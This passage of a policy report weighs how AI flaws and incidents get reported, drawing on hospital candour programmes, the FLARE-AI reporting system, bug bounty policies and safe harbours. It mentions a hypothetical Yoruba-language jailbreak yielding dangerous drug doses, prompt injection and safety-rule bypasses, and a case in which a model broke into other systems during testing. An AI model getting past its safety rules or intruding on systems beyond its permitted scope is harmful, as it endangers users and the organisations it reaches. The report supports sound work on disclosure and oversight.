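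Lambert, Centomani and colleagues (2016) studied a similar programme at a hospital system in Chicago from 2002 to 2014. After it began, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports, and claims fell by about half. A chance fluctuation is less likely over so many years, but other changes at the hospital could still explain some of the difference.

The strongest of these studies, by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none, and the programme made no significant difference to the other outcomes. However, the four hospitals had volunteered and may have been better managed to begin with. Together, the studies suggest that a well-run programme of candour and compensation need not increase legal costs, but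 they don't establish that it will reduce them.

None of these results shows that patients became safer. Claims can fall because fewer people are injured, because patients forgive a hospital that apologises, or because they accept an early offer worth less than a court would have awarded. More incident reports give a hospital more to learn from, but someone still has to correct the faults they reveal.

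Protecting an apology without offering compensation appears to achieve less. Many American states stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) examined malpractice claims in states with and without such laws and found that the laws did not reduce doctors' risk of being sued. The risk increased for some doctors, possibly because an apology alerted patients to an error that they could then prove with other evidence. A law that protected an AI company's incident reports but left all the underlying records open to plaintiffs could likewise fail to reduce the company's risk of being sued, or even increase it.

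### How an outsider reports a flaw

Outside researchers find many flaws that developers miss, but they often don't know where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for passing reports on. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that puts part of this into practice.

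Suppose a researcher finds that phrasing questions a certain way in Yoruba makes three companies' chatbots recommend dangerous doses of a drug. The researcher starts by filling in a standard report. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* says this report should identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also include how often the problem appears, such as "30 dangerous answers in 100 attempts", which is more useful to engineers than a single screenshot.

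People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI then state whether it has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports about such material need separate handling, because even possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, and the answers about harm and malicious use determine which questions come next, so a researcher reporting a wrong dose doesn't have to answer questions about hackers.

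The researcher can keep the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Each developer that receives it checks that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is and assigns somebody to fix it. Its engineers need to know which version of the model the researcher used, and whether it was on the developer's website or in another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave these details to an open text box.

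The three companies also need to coordinate, because if one publishes its fix immediately, attackers may learn how to exploit the other two chatbots. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass the report to everyone affected, allow a period for repairs, consider requests to extend it and eventually inform the public. Organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center already do this for ordinary software flaws.

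Developers do not seem to do much of this coordination themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Outsiders would not see all private sharing, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities. But a researcher who reports a flaw to one company can't assume that the report will protect another company's users.

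FLARE-AI makes it easier to contact all three, though nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't prepare the reports that regulators require, so a developer that receives a report through FLARE-AI must still determine whether the law requires it to notify the AI Office or California.

### What companies accept and pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay people for reporting valid flaws. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies.

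Even those policies favour flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. For each type of flaw, the table shows how often companies that mentioned it accepted reports about it.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or stealing a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 10 | 4 |
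| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies reasonably explained that they may be unable to reproduce an unusual answer, and that invented facts are so common that paying for each example would be expensive and teach engineers little. But Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents concern unsafe content, while the policies focus on technical vulnerabilities. A researcher could therefore be paid for showing how to steal a model but not for showing that it gives Yoruba speakers dangerous advice.

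A bounty can cover social harms if a company writes suitable rules. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in software it had used to crop users' photographs. It asked for evidence of harm to groups of people instead of security faults, and judged entries partly on how many people the harm might affect. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Developers could use the same approach to look for patterns of error without paying for every wrong answer.

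Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Terms of service often forbid automated questioning or "reverse engineering", which a thorough test may involve. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. Those percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 companies promised researchers some protection. The promise normally binds only the company that makes it. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but a study of biased or harmful answers may not count as security research.

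### Whether a safe harbour would produce useful reports

Developers give up little by protecting outside researchers, because they can still sue anyone who breaks the rules of the programme. Protecting the developers themselves from fines or lawsuits is more controversial. The argument for doing so has four premises: fear of liability discourages developers from reporting, protection would lead them to report more, the reports would make people safer, and this benefit would outweigh the loss of deterrence.

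The first premise has some direct support. Google's memo about its Google+ flaw warned of regulatory interest, and a judge found that Meta's lawyers had apparently told researchers to remove or block findings to limit liability. But fear of liability may matter less than companies and professionals say. Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where patients are less likely to sue. Attitudes to admitting errors were similar in both countries, and doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Survey answers may not match behaviour after a real mistake, but the result suggests that shame and professional habits also keep people quiet. A safe harbour would not remove a company's fear of losing customers.

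Denmark's experience supports the premise that people report more when they are protected, at least when the law also requires reports and keeps them confidential. Experience with apology laws gives reason not to rely on partial protection. For AI developers, confidentiality may matter more than immunity, because it reduces reputational as well as legal risk and can keep a warning from prompting a rival to speed up.

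The third premise depends on what happens to the reports. A report that United's pilots had nearly hit a mountain was useful only to crews who received it. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to other government bodies but does not require anybody to tell other developers about a flaw they share. Protecting the companies that file reports would achieve very little unless the agency analyses the reports and warns the companies that need to know.

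The premise about deterrence is the hardest to test. Suppose AI developers have 100 incidents a year and report 20 of them, and each report has a one-in-five chance of preventing a similar incident elsewhere. The reports prevent 4 incidents, leaving 96. If a safe harbour raised the share reported to 60%, the reports would prevent 12 and leave 88. But companies that no longer feared penalties might become less careful. If this raised the original number of incidents above about 109, more incidents would remain than without the safe harbour (109 × 0.88 ≈ 96). If each report had only a one-in-twenty chance of preventing another incident, a rise of just over 2% in the original number would cancel the benefit.

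An American environmental programme is closer than the aviation system to what AI companies would need. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid most of the penalty, but the Environmental Protection Agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies which disclosed violations under the programme later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which is some evidence that leniency does not make companies careless. However, companies chose whether to take part, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing to disclose.

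### Negligence and secrecy

Critics argue that immunity lets careless companies escape responsibility. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It reported this through a programme that normally spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and stop it at once. But Southwest kept flying the planes for several more days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and later inspections found cracks in six of them. The FAA eventually proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The programme's conditions were sensible, but the official responsible did not enforce them.

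One response is to protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from using a company's required incident report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Plaintiffs can still obtain the company's other records and question its staff. The European Commission has taken a weaker position on AI. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

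In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, such a rule could stop a plaintiff from quoting what OpenAI reported to a regulator, but not from obtaining the original message in which on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. This would preserve much of the deterrent. It would also leave OpenAI with some reason to keep fewer records, so the rule should require companies to preserve their logs and test results. The European Commission's code asks signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years.

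A narrower safe harbour could reduce fines while leaving victims free to seek compensation. It could exclude deliberate or repeated violations, and any problem a company reports only after learning that a journalist or regulator already knows about it. It could also require the company to fix the problem by a set date. Each condition makes the protection easier to justify but less certain, and a company's lawyers may advise silence if they can't tell in advance whether a report would qualify.

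The other main objection is that confidential reports leave the public uninformed. A hospital choosing a chatbot could not learn from California that the system had been involved in a critical incident, because the state's incident reports are exempt from public records requests. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare audit systems in fields such as finance and health and identify public disclosure of results as one of the features that make audits effective. They warn that without disclosure, companies may ignore unwelcome findings or hide them behind confidentiality agreements.

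California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Anonymity works well in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description detailed enough to be useful may reveal which one was responsible. If officials remove those details, readers may learn little more than the number of incidents, which could be zero because the laws define incidents so narrowly.

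Regulators could keep a report confidential while a company repairs the flaw, then publish the facts and the company's name after a fixed period, such as 90 days. That would reduce the danger to users, but companies would still fear for their reputations, so fewer might volunteer reports. This drawback matters less for incidents that the law already requires them to report. For voluntary reports of flaws that have harmed nobody, it may be reasonable to grant companies permanent anonymity in exchange for information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

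People directly affected should not have to wait for a public summary. Hospitals in the Michigan programme told injured patients what had happened without announcing each case publicly. An AI developer could likewise report confidentially to a regulator and promptly warn any organisation whose systems its model had broken into. The organisation could then fix the vulnerability and decide whether to sue.
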